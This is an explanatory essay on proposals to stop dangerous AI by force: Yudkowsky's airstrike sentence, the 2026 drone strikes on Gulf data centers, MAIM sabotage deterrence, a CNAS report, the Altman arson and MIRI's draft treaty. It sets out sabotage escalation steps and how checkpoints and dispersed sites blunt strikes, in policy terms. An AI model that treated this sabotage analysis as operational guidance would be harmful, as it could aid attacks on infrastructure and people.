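Few states would rebuild fifteen times, and Syria did not rebuild once. Still, a coalition that strikes once has to be ready to strike again, and the target may harden or hide the project a little better each time. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, points out that over the years a hostile regime may fall or diplomacy may succeed, as it did when Libya gave up its nuclear program. The institute uses this as an argument for waiting instead of striking, but a delay caused by a strike can also be worthwhile because it gives such changes more time to happen. For Yudkowsky, a delay has value only if people use it to make AI safe or to get the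 target to join the ban.

### The data centers hit in the 2026 war

Early on 1 March 2026, during the second Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and soon afterward another came down close to a third in Bahrain. These may have been the first data centers any country targeted in a war. Iran was firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states in retaliation for the killing of Khamenei, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

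Amazon first blamed "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire at one site, and only later confirmed the drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage. Banks, payment services and delivery companies in the region lost some of their online services.

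On 3 March Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More strikes followed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that, during a later truce, Amazon still expected repairs to take months.

A country with a much weaker air force than America's can put a modern data center out of action for months without destroying every computer in it. A data center needs constant electricity and cooling, and both depend on equipment that is hard to protect and may be slow to replace. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that shortages of copper, transformer steel and optical parts would hold back both civilian and military computing.

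These were commercial sites, though, not built to survive a war. Amazon's customers could move their work to its data centers in other countries. A government that expected an attack would put air defenses around its cluster, keep spare transformers and spread the work over several sites. The strikes in the Gulf don't show how well these measures would work.

The strikes are even less informative about escalation. Iran and the United States were already at war, so nobody can separate the response to the attack on the data centers from the rest of the fighting. In peacetime, a strike on a cluster would be the first act of violence, and the country attacked would have to decide whether a war had begun.

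FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, also points out that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial infrastructure as industry. This makes data centers tempting targets in wartime, and it makes a strike under Yudkowsky's plan more likely to be misread, because a coalition that meant to stop a training run could knock out part of a nuclear power's military communications.

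### What survives when the building is gone

Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied onto a disk. A model with a trillion internal numbers, or weights, at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A partly trained model needs several times as much space because the training program also stores information about recent adjustments, but it still fits on a few drives.

Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model because chips often fail in large clusters. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and each time the engineers restarted it from a saved copy. If a project kept recent copies at another site, an airstrike would destroy hardware but erase only a few hours of training progress. The team could resume as soon as it found other chips.

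How long that takes depends on how the project has spread its chips. Suppose it has k sites of equal size that work on one run, and that the run would need another R months on all of them. After losing one site, the project needs R × k/(k − 1) months, so the delay is

R / (k − 1)

If a project has three months to go, losing one of two sites delays it by three months, losing one of four by one month, and losing one of ten by ten days. The formula doesn't apply to a project with a single site, which would have to wait for new hardware. A coalition facing ten sites would have to hit most of them, which looks much more like a war than the single strike in Yudkowsky's example.

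Splitting a run between sites used to be difficult because the chips had to exchange results constantly. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In their tests this cut communication about 500-fold. The company Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/350 of what GPT-4 used, so it doesn't prove that the largest runs can work over such distances. Large companies can also connect a few big sites by fast private cable, as Google did for its first Gemini models.

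Spare chips shorten the delay further. A good share of the world's AI chips is probably waiting for installation at any time, so a state may have replacements in a warehouse, though it would also need somewhere to install them. xAI said it built the first half of its Colossus cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, in an old factory in 122 days. xAI worked fast and had excellent access to suppliers, but its example suggests that a rich state with chips in storage could resume its project in months.

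A strike does far more if the target can't get new chips. In a parallel case, France declined to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor after the raid, and Iraq never got another. If a coalition controlled most chip factories and refused to supply a violator, destroying 100,000 chips could set a project back by years. The effect of a strike therefore depends heavily on other parts of Yudkowsky's plan, and without control over chips it may only be an expensive interruption.

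Timing matters even more, because a leading model may need only a few GPUs to run once it is trained, so bombing the cluster then would come too late. Other countries might also have the model by then. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found every American AI data center vulnerable to Chinese spies. If spies copied a dangerous model, a strike on its maker would not remove the copy. These risks support Yudkowsky's choice of an early trigger, the construction of the cluster, although the coalition knows least about the cluster's purpose at that stage.

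Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage, make a good argument that states can't easily protect the clusters for the most advanced AI by putting them underground, because they are so large and give off so much heat. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow is a poor comparison, because centrifuges need little power. A hundred thousand H100s draw 140 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat that must be removed. But a state could cool a thousand of them in a tunnel, and that is enough to break MIRI's proposed limit. As the limit on training compute fell, the ban would eventually cover clusters small enough to bury.

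### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two years after the TIME essay, three people with much closer ties to government and industry than its author took up the idea of attacking data centers but left out the moratorium. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named their scheme of deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive.

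*Superintelligence Strategy* and *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* give the same two reasons for rivals to act. A state that builds a superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten the survival of every other state. An American project would therefore alarm Beijing or Moscow whether or not the Americans could control the result. This makes deterrence easier to explain than it is in Yudkowsky's plan, because a leader who dismisses the idea of AI killing everyone may still fear a rival with overwhelming military power.

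The response would escalate in steps:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage that makes the training go badly without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks on the data center or the power supply it depends on.
4. Physical attacks on data centers.
5. Threats against targets unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary because the earlier ones are cheap and effective. They want states to agree on the order of the steps in advance. They also recommend building AI data centers far from cities, to limit deaths in an attack, and making them more open to outside observation.

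*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of how things already stand. It argues that the great powers can sabotage one another's AI projects and would have reason to, so the remaining task is to make this situation stable. Yudkowsky's plan, by contrast, depends on a coalition that doesn't exist.

The two also disagree about a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary one because militaries want some of the dangerous abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They expect states to break any such treaty unless the threat of force backs it. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this, which is why his plan includes airstrikes to enforce a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead let AI development continue and threaten sabotage only against a bid for dominance.

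Under MAIM, the United States is a target as well as a possible attacker. Each government judges the threat from its rivals by its own fears and is restrained only by what the others might do. Yudkowsky's coalition would instead apply one rule to every country, starting with its own members.

### What the Stokes report recommends

In late August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House. AGI is AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The headlines about the report were dramatic, even a fairly sober one such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up the idea as bombing Chinese data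 centers "to smithereens".

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes nine recommendations, none of which calls for bombing. The most relevant is to hold a scenario exercise that tests "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. The rest include opening diplomatic channels with China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and softening its effects on society.

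The headlines did have a basis in the report, however. Stokes discusses strikes, including preventive strikes before China has AGI, and wants American agencies to study whether they would be feasible. The French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his warning that this is the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He appears to want the government to think through an attack before a crisis forces a hurried decision.

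His report also weakens the case for an attack. It concludes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might fail. If so, China reaching AGI would be a serious setback for Washington but perhaps not worth a war. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AGI making a country dominant, since he expects a superhuman AI to kill its makers too.

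| | Yudkowsky | Hendrycks and colleagues | Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | A coalition that has banned large training runs | Any rival with the means | The United States |
| Against what | A large cluster outside the ban | A bid for AI dominance | A Chinese project close to AGI |
| The attacker's own AI work | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Place of airstrikes | Enforce the ban if warnings fail | Late step, probably unnecessary | Option to study in advance |

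The Chinese press said little about the qualifications. The news site Guancha called the idea utterly reckless in a headline and accused the think tank of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, similarly called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how someone might use them in the future.

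Their objection applies more strongly to Stokes than to Yudkowsky. An American strike to keep China from winning a race that America is still running would look like aggression, and no Chinese government could treat it as the enforcement of a common rule. Yudkowsky's plan avoids this problem only if the attackers have shut down their own clusters.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

All three plans must define when an attack becomes justified, which is hardest when the trigger is what an AI can do rather than a building. Stokes concedes that AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case no government would know when China was close to it. Abecassis prefers an earlier red line, such as the concentration of chips, which is easier to see but covers many harmless projects. A state enforcing it would have to threaten war over projects that probably would not hurt it.

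Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They fear confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because states have far less clarity about the rules. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on its own guess about what a rival's computers are doing.

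Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI labs is lax, so spies can find out a good deal. The espionage report that Perrigo described supports this for American data centers, but it doesn't show that the United States can learn as much about Chinese ones. A country that fears sabotage will presumably improve its security, and if both sides did so, each would know less about the other and have more reason to assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for more openness partly for this reason, but a state that publishes the location and purpose of its clusters makes them easier to attack.

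A rival also might not fear AI enough to act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a probability of about 70% to the first premise of the MAIM argument, roughly that China would expect to lose its power if the United States built superintelligence. One reason to doubt the premise is that even a superintelligence might not be able to disarm a nuclear state. Nuclear command systems can stay off outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive any attempt to disable them. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it has less need to start a war over a data center, though this would not reassure someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

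Some evidence on escalation comes from exercises in which RAND, an American research organization, had participants respond to an imagined AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses. This evidence is limited to what people say in an afternoon's exercise, but it suggests that belief in a decisive lead pushes governments toward attack, whether or not such a lead exists.

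In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall calls talk of bombing data centers irresponsible and worries that it is "taking hold in capitals around the world". Defenders of MAIM have to weigh this risk, because planning for sabotage may prevent a reckless project but may also get governments used to the idea that a rival's computers are a reason for war.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes resilience instead. During the Cold War, the superpowers became less likely to strike first once each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Similarly, a country that expects to withstand a rival's AGI has less reason to attack the project, and a country whose AI industry can survive sabotage is a less tempting target. This could make a race between governments safer, but it would do nothing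 about an AI that nobody can control. It would also lead states to protect their data centers, making the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed less likely to work.

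## The backlash over the airstrike sentence

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published the essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted it at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. He had first asked about the Future of Life Institute's letter and whether the government would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, replied that a "comprehensive process" was under way and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published in October 2022.

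Doocy then brought up an expert from MIRI who expected that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process and soon afterward thanked him for the drama.

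People who shared Yudkowsky's fears compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which officials laugh off a comet that is about to destroy the Earth. The comparison is a little unfair. The laughter followed Doocy's deadpan understatement, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, so the room may have been laughing at him as much as at the idea. Doocy asked only about the pause and extinction, so nobody was laughing at airstrikes. Fox News also left the airstrike sentence out of its report. It asked the National Security Council for the administration's view and had received no comment after more than 24 hours.

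### What the headlines did to the text

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication for the industry that runs these buildings, quoted the sentence accurately. Its summary was that Yudkowsky "believes we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". That is blunter than his wording, but "prepared" and "rogue" keep the strike conditional, and the article then printed the whole passage, including the part about a country outside the agreement. It left out the line about risking a nuclear exchange, so its readers got a milder version of the plan than TIME's did. (It also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tweeted a month earlier that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, partly for getting so many people interested in building advanced AI.)

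Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was harsher than Yudkowsky's text but close to it. He did ask governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The article was less accurate. Vice wrote that he proposed to "threaten to nuke countries" that keep researching AI, which he did not, although it printed his actual sentences a few paragraphs later. Vice also described his proposed limit on computing power as a limit on "power draw", meaning electricity, and named the United States and China as the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centers, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them on the same side.

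People on social media shortened the claim further, to "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". The charge that people like Yudkowsky advocate violence is older than the airstrike sentence. On 10 February 2023, almost seven weeks before the essay, he complained of a campaign to fabricate that story. He added that he did accept force by governments. He said he would in principle support police or military action to shut down laboratories making more dangerous viruses, and would back a treaty against large AI training runs.

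### The reply of 30 March 2023

Yudkowsky answered the charge that he was advocating violence on Twitter on 30 March, a day before his note on nuclear strikes. He argued that every law rests on force. People who break the law go to jail, and guards may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He concluded that anyone who proposes a law or a treaty should say openly what force it may require.

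He credited this rule to two writers. George Orwell thought that totalitarian governments win support for brutal policies by describing them in euphemisms that hide the harm. The science fiction author Robert Heinlein thought that unarmed citizens should not feel morally superior to the armed police and soldiers who defend them. Yudkowsky sided mostly with Heinlein and added an opinion that many people would reject, that threatening to do something terrible and never having to do it is morally not very different from doing it. On this view, he can't excuse the airstrike sentence by saying that the strike would probably never happen, and has to defend the strike itself.

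Yudkowsky then separated lawful force from what people ordinarily call violence. Someone who says "I don't endorse violence" isn't usually objecting to taxes or the police. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he thought a case could be made for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. His main example was a city councilor who enforces restrictive building rules. He thinks such rules are wrong, but wrote that shooting the councilor would harm society, and that the shooter would be misusing language if he said the councilor had been violent first. He thought that critics who called a proposed treaty "violence" were making the same mistake and might even encourage terrorism. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was among those who also defended the distinction, since calling both a speed limit and a murder "violence" makes it harder to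 say what is wrong with the murder.

This is a good answer to the claim that he was urging people to attack AI companies, but it works less well for an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) argued at the time that attacking countries whether or not they had signed was no way to enforce a treaty, and that talk of treaties "with teeth" hid the fact that Yudkowsky meant war. Another commenter asked what would happen to a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly flouted it. It would probably face retaliation, perhaps military. That is plausible, but even if other governments expected a military response and sympathized with it, that would not make it law enforcement.

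Yudkowsky also wrote that he had been frank about the treaty's downsides so that honest opponents could argue that the downsides outweighed the benefits, and some did.

### Nuclear war over a speculative danger

Vice made this objection forcefully, arguing that nuclear weapons exist and everyone has seen what they do, while a superhuman AI might arrive in six months, in six years or never. The risk of nuclear war was also rising, because the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was effectively dead and China was building more warheads. Vice called the AI of the day mindless "stochastic parrots", a phrase it credited to the researcher Timnit Gebru, and said the technology's harms were more ordinary, such as police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. It concluded that Yudkowsky was "inventing a monster" and demanding that world leaders fear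 it as much as he did.

The investor Marc Andreessen took up the argument that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He writes that AI is math and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This part of his case is weak because a system doesn't have to be alive to be very good at bringing about some result, which is all Yudkowsky's argument requires. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player.

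Andreessen's argument is stronger when he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He thinks these questions go mostly unanswered, while the proposed precautions "may require large amounts of physical violence and death". Yudkowsky agrees that nobody knows where the danger begins, but concludes that governments should draw the line early. That uncertainty alone doesn't support either position. A rule against any action that might end in catastrophe would forbid both building the AI and launching an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country, so someone has to estimate both risks, even if the estimates are poor.

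Vice described the danger from AI as hypothetical, but it no longer is in the way Vice meant. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He writes that people would have dismissed such a danger as fantasy in 2024. Misuse of a model like that could do enormous harm. It doesn't follow that a later model will kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's justification for risking nuclear war depends on that claim.

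Vice also thought the plan politically impossible. The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice found it hard to imagine Washington accepting a Chinese strike on a data center in San Antonio. It called the idea that one nuclear superpower could talk another out of AI research "asinine" and said the idea ignored centuries of history. Yudkowsky had already written that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether an unlikely plan is worth proposing.

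His later reply draws on the history of nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow its spread, despite hating each other, and ordinary people never had to take daily orders from inspectors. Rivals can therefore work together when both are frightened. But the two superpowers kept their own weapons and mainly restrained other countries, whereas a worldwide ban on large training runs would require the leading AI powers to give up the technology themselves.

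The public was perhaps less hostile than Vice assumed. In a poll that spring, 46% of Americans, and 60% of adults under 30, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. Some of them may still have been unwilling to risk a war over AI.

### Praise for candor, and the cost to moderates

Several people who did not accept the plan still liked that Yudkowsky had stated it openly. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote that he appreciated "the intellectual honesty" and looked down on people who predict doom but won't say things like this. A commenter on the effective altruist forum also praised Yudkowsky's consistency. He thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who, like him, puts it below 20%. He was thinking of strikes on China; strikes on a weaker country might make sense even at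 20%.

Another commenter feared that the candor would hurt everyone else who worked on AI safety. He did not expect the demand for a ban to succeed, so he thought the movement would lose its credibility for nothing. He also thought it would become harder to work with people who cared about alignment but wanted to use AI to improve the world. A sympathetic blogger partly agreed. He thought the proposal was the only sane one anyone had made, given Yudkowsky's beliefs, but he would have asked for the same treaty without the two widely quoted sentences.

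Andreessen's essay suggests that the worry was reasonable. He says the people who fear extinction by AI want restrictions ranging from a ban on development "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and he links to the TIME essay. He calls their whole position extreme, says it is "already calling for physical violence", and compares them with California cults, some of which ended in killings. Most of those people had not called for violence. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen was treating one man's extreme views as typical.

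Jacobs is right about the fallacy, but Yudkowsky's sentence made it easy to commit. It is hard to say how much harm the sentence did, because Andreessen had plenty of other criticisms. He also accused safety researchers of being paid to spread fear and suspected AI executives of wanting regulation to keep out competitors.

One anecdote offers slight evidence that the essay could win people over to a moderate position. A poster on the same forum sent it to four friends who did not work on AI, were not effective altruists and lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts took the idea seriously, it made sense to slow down drastically. Another found the danger intuitive and wanted safeguards, but thought the essay was overwrought and had gaps in its argument. Both came away supporting caution, which is much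 less than Yudkowsky was asking for. The poster, who was worried about AI, had picked the friends and admitted that they were not typical TIME readers. Another member of the forum thought that nobody should show the essay to newcomers, because it might put them off effective altruism.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The charge of inciting violence came back in 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), gives the prosecution's account. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owned. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. the man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

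Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They found incendiary devices, kerosene and a three-part document. The first part, "Your Last Warning", listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Its author wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

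Moreno-Gama faces a federal explosives charge, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and a federal charge over an unregistered weapon, which carries up to 10. In a statement his office published with the charges on 13 April, Craig Missakian, the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California, said the office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy. Moreno-Gama also faces a local charge of attempted murder and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

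NonZero Newsletter reported that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, connected the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" among "the Doomers". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and saw a long process of radicalization.

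Weiss-Blatt's version of the charge is the hardest for Yudkowsky to answer, because she doesn't accuse him of calling for violence. She told Fortune (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even without such a call. Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force doesn't help him much against this, because a desperate reader may believe his warning of extinction and ignore his call for treaties.

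The document found on the suspect gives her some support, since its author was plainly thinking about extinction by AI. The suspect also seems to have followed PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The Decoder (2026) reported that moderators of PauseAI's Discord server had warned him about an ambiguous message and banned him after the attack. The link to Yudkowsky's essay is much weaker. The complaint mentions neither Yudkowsky nor airstrikes, and the suspect was a teenager when TIME published the essay. If the suspect's lawyer is right about the psychosis, it will be hard to say what any text contributed to the attack.

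People can also turn to violence over AI without any theory of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city council member in Indianapolis who had backed a data center in his district. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The police gave no motive, but the project was unpopular with some residents. (Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had used shooting a city councilor over building rules as his example of violence he opposed.)

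PauseAI says it protests only peacefully and warned that people with real concerns and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. If so, pressing such groups to keep quiet could make attacks more likely. The group has an obvious interest in saying this, but its moderators did notice the suspect and warn him.

### Why Yudkowsky says violence would fail

Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April 2026. He condemns the attack and argues that nobody could prevent superhuman AI this way.

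In many causes, results are roughly proportional to effort. Activists who block one coal plant, for example, keep that plant's carbon out of the air. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different because a single success anywhere would kill everyone. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research today would delay everyone's death by less than 5%, because the pace of research isn't proportional to the number of people doing it. If any one researcher were lost, somebody else would make another advance a few months later. He compares a violent believer to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

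When people ask why he doesn't attack AI companies himself, he asks them to imagine the headline about his arrest and whether they would conclude from it that AI had stopped forever. Garry's List, a website hostile to what it calls AI doomerism, quoted a similar answer under the heading "The Most Revealing Answer". Its complaint is presumably that he rejects violence because it fails rather than because it is wrong. That isn't quite fair, since he also writes that he wants Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night" and ends by saying that he wants to save Altman too. But he relies mostly on the practical argument, because he expects it to reach readers whom a moral appeal wouldn't convince.

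One reader thought the puppies were a poor comparison for those readers, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas someone who attacks an AI executive believes the executive is part of the cause. The attacker may hope to gain a little time or frighten others out of the industry. Yudkowsky's own account allows for a small delay, so besides showing that one attack can't stop AI, he needs his second argument, that violence drives away the public and the politicians whose support a ban requires.

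To argue against violence, Yudkowsky cites statistics that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in countries with working police. Another reader had reviewed the research on protests and came to a similar but more hesitant view. He was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. A third reader distrusted the research itself, because few scholars want to write a paper showing that violence works, and violent movements that win tend to rewrite their history. Even a reader who shares these doubts should accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a ban has to hold in every country, and frightening people in San Francisco does nothing about a lab in Beijing. Violence would also make it easier for governments to dismiss everyone who wants a treaty.

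Yudkowsky also accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of taunting their opponents for not being violent. He reads this as proof that they expect violence to help their side, though he adds that they are "bad apples and not a bad barrel". The writer Mike Solana made a version of the taunt in 2023, when he argued that people like Yudkowsky could not really believe in doom, or they would already be killing to prevent it, while also arguing that their words would get someone killed. Yudkowsky is right to answer that whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on whether someone might use the belief as an excuse, and that being afraid of a disaster doesn't make violence a way to prevent it.

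He accepts that leaders of a movement have to ask their followers to stay peaceful, and he thinks that is about all anyone can ask of them. He argues that some people in any large population are mentally ill, and that if everyone kept silent about a danger for fear of how one of them might react, nobody could discuss dangers. This is a sound defense of the right to speak. Weiss-Blatt could still reply that how someone speaks matters, and that repeatedly telling frightened young people they are almost certain to die does harm even if the speaker sincerely believes it.

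### Could a careful reader misread the essay?

Yudkowsky is right that he never wrote "bombing datacenters", and anyone who attributes those words to him in quotation marks has made up a quote. Some of the people he confronted told him the difference was not important. He replies that if the change is worth lying about, it must be important.

"Bombing datacenters" is not an absurd paraphrase, since an airstrike on a data center is a bombing, but it omits who would do it and when. A reader may picture a man with a truck bomb, which Yudkowsky says he did not mean. Andreessen's phrase "military airstrikes on datacenters" makes clear that armed forces would do it, but it omits the international ban and the country defying it.

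A careful reader would not take the essay as a call for individuals to attack anyone. The sentence begins with intelligence about a country outside an agreement, and private citizens can't carry out airstrikes. The essay also did not call for any strike in 2023. One forum commenter's loosely worded summary suggested that it did, and he corrected it when someone pointed this out.

The nuclear reading is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky wrote on 31 March that anyone reading the text plainly would see that it ruled out a nuclear first strike, unless somebody had already misled them about it. A LessWrong member who reposted that note disagreed. Some people on the forum seemed to have arrived at the nuclear reading on their own, probably after reading quickly. These readers knew Yudkowsky's work and mostly wished him well, so many of TIME's readers could easily have made the same mistake.

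In 2026 he described the strike as force "to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption", which is also clearer than what he published in 2023. The 2023 essay lists the ban, the tracking and the airstrike as a series of short commands, and does not mention warnings or sanctions coming first, or how well the ban would be working by then. A careful reader could reasonably imagine a coalition much quicker to use force than the one he later described.

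His clarifications do not answer the objection in Vice's headline. He wanted governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, and he has never taken that back. In March 2023 he had asked critics to judge the policy by its real downsides, so a reader appalled by that risk had understood the essay well enough.

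## The 2025 treaty draft that spelled out the essay's demands

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that fills in most of what Yudkowsky had left out of his TIME essay. The essay set out its policy in three paragraphs, while the draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the precedent for each. It specifies a numerical compute limit, an agency to enforce it, and conditions for using force. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon and offer it as an end goal for AI policy.

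The team had changed the plan several times by then. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) presented a version with sixteen articles and an international agency modeled on the IAEA. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. It has the same limits on training as the November draft but puts a council of fifteen countries in charge, while the November draft's council has two members, the United States and China.

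### Limits on training

Governments would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. To get approval, they would hand over the training code, open the training data to inspection and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. The agreement's technical agency could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

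The draft sets a separate limit for existing models, which nobody could train further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, and no government can recall the copies. People could therefore keep using such models but would not be allowed to change them much.

The main limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both would stay in use, but their makers could not legally train a successor on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows where the danger starts and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same compute. They compare the limit to the Washington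 Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Yudkowsky wanted the limit on training compute to fall as methods improved, but the draft has no schedule for lowering it. The head of the technical agency could lower the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

### Chips and inspectors

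Under Article V, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and place it under inspection at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A company with a large data center could keep its chips there, but a laboratory with three ordinary AI servers might have to move them to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Owners would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

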